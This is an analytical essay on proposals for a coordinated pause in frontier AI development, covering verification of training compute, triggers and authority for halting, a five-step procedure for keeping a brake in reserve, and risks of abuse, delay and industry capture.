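On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which argues that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt development of the most advanced AI. It reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and warns that AI may eventually design its own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow or halt its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

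A coordinated pause would work only if well-funded developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions and could check on one another. They would also have to settle what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic considers checking on AI training harder than checking on nuclear missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many ordinary purposes. A developer that cheated might also take the lead. Countries have built ways to verify arms treaties, but they needed decades to develop the equipment and the trust.

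Compute is the easiest part to check. Carlsmith points out that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and that large data centres need a lot of power. Inspectors could visit these centres, and chips could report their location. Research into better methods leaves far fewer traces. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme despite a treaty banning it, and Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret AI research would be frightening in itself.

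Letting a country resume AI development may be as hard as making it stop. The country would have to show an international body that its next model was safe, and the evidence might include its most valuable methods. If some of the inspectors came from a rival country, it would expect those methods to leak. Carlsmith offers no full solution, though he suggests that AI might help with verification.

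Anthropic and OpenAI also differed on who should decide how fast AI advances. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέτει θέμα παγκόσμιας επιβράδυνσης στην ανάπτυξη frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had argued a day earlier that no single laboratory should decide this, and that democratic governments should ultimately make the rules. By September the heads of OpenAI and xAI had agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, but President Trump rejected it because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

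### Keeping a measure in reserve

These proposals, together with the experience of OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest a procedure for a company or a government that wants a brake it can rely on:

1. Write down the trigger, and decide what to do if nobody can tell whether a model has met it. Doubt was enough to bring in safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and for OpenAI's Astra. For a more burdensome measure, doubt could start a short pause and confirmation could extend it.
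2. Name the person or body who may act. In a company, one officer could order a stop of a few days and the board could approve a longer one. Across an industry, the decision should belong to a regulator that builds no AI itself, much as the American aviation authority certifies aircraft without making them.
3. Rehearse the whole sequence on real work, from the first alert to the restart. OpenAI learned that its automatic stop was faulty only when it failed during an incident, and built its central halt system afterwards. Governments could practise by calling up the reserve corps for an exercise.
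4. Keep the measure up to date. A limit on training compute that is meant to hold capability steady has to halve every eight months at Ho and colleagues' rate, so after two years it should be an eighth of the original.
5. Set an end date and a test for ending sooner. The people in charge should have to renew the measure if they want it to continue, and a developer should know what evidence would let it go on to the next stage.

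California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows why the fourth step matters. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, which is why Winter and Bullock would let an agency set such definitions.

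The test for ending a pause is the hardest part to write. Carlsmith rejects very high fixed standards, such as a formal proof of safety, because people face other dangers while they wait. He weighs the benefits of another year of delay against its harms. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. Another year of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least some threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, which depends on how much weight one gives to future generations.

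The length of the best pause depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom's example, in which the best pause was 1.3 years, used a yearly rate of 2.5 percent, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. At 0.75 percent, the same simple calculation gives a pause of about six years. A developer or a regulator should therefore agree on such figures before a pause begins, when nobody yet knows which figures would suit them.

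### Will the brake still work, and who will control it?

An unused power may disappear before anyone needs it. Experts leave, budgets shrink and a new government can cancel its predecessor's plans. The Biden administration's reporting rule never became permanent, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause without ever pausing under it.

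Winter and Bullock's measures are partly protected against this because officials would use most of them every week, and an agency that tests each new model can't easily forget how. Winter and Bullock also want Congress to put CAISI's role into law, which would make that role harder to abolish than a programme that rests on an executive order. The power to stop development is less protected, because officials should rarely use it and people may not notice if it no longer works. Regular drills would at least show whether it does.

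A prepared power may also tempt people to use it too soon or for the wrong purpose. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators who hold a power may start to see reasons to use it where there are none, and reply that elected politicians should supervise them. They add that most of their measures would give a government little new power over anyone. This second point is a good defence of reporting rules and whistleblower protection, but only because those measures cannot stop a company.

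The risk of abuse is greater for a power that can actually slow AI. Winter and Bullock describe how the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract dispute. They add that a government might need to take the same kind of action quickly in a real emergency. Political supervision may not help if politicians are the ones abusing the power. One reader of Bullock's (2026) shorter version of the argument noted that the Supreme Court had just ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which has often acted as the technology regulator.

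Carlsmith mainly fears an international brake that puts all advanced AI development into one project, or relies on one country's military dominance to enforce the rules. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to work openly and giving their powers an expiry date. The industry could also capture a regulator. Members of the reserve corps, for instance, might be advising on measures that would lose their usual employers money. A government could reduce that conflict of interest by also drawing on universities and independent testers, and by keeping the final decision with its own staff.

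### Late evidence and convenient delay

A government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continues and a legislature takes a year to respond to a warning, the models it regulates will handle tasks eight times as long as the models that prompted the warning could. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that institutions often underestimate this kind of growth. The International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade.

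They propose doing the slow work before the evidence arrives, so that only the decision remains. This shortens the delay but still leaves the hardest judgement to be made under pressure, as another of Bullock's readers pointed out. A trigger that responds to forecasts or doubt helps more. It will sometimes slow development unnecessarily, so the first response should be short and easy to reverse. Even such a trigger would be too late for a danger that appears within days, so a developer that expects such a danger needs its safeguards working beforehand.

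Preparation can also become an excuse for doing nothing else. The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of wanting people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself asks rivals to slow down*. Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) notes that the company had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before its statement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed to the timing, which suggests that Chinese readers may doubt an American company's motives for proposing a joint pause.

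Anthropic later decided to delay a training run on its own, which counts at least partly against Marcus's charge. In June the company had argued that a pause by one developer would accomplish much less than a joint one, so it went further than its statement required. But six weeks is a short delay, and the joint pause it asked for has still not happened.

Some people want strict rules now. Bullock replies that building capacity is still better than the present situation, and that they can support it while campaigning for more. That is a reasonable answer to campaigners, but a company or government could still point to its preparations whenever someone asks it to slow down.

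Deadlines for the preparations would make that excuse harder to use. A developer could publish the date of its last full drill, let outside evaluators confirm the result, and agree not to start its next large training run until it had passed the drill. Governments could set themselves similar deadlines for hiring staff and testing their channels for sharing information. A developer that missed its deadline would lose some of its lead while it finished the work, which would give it a reason to prepare on time.
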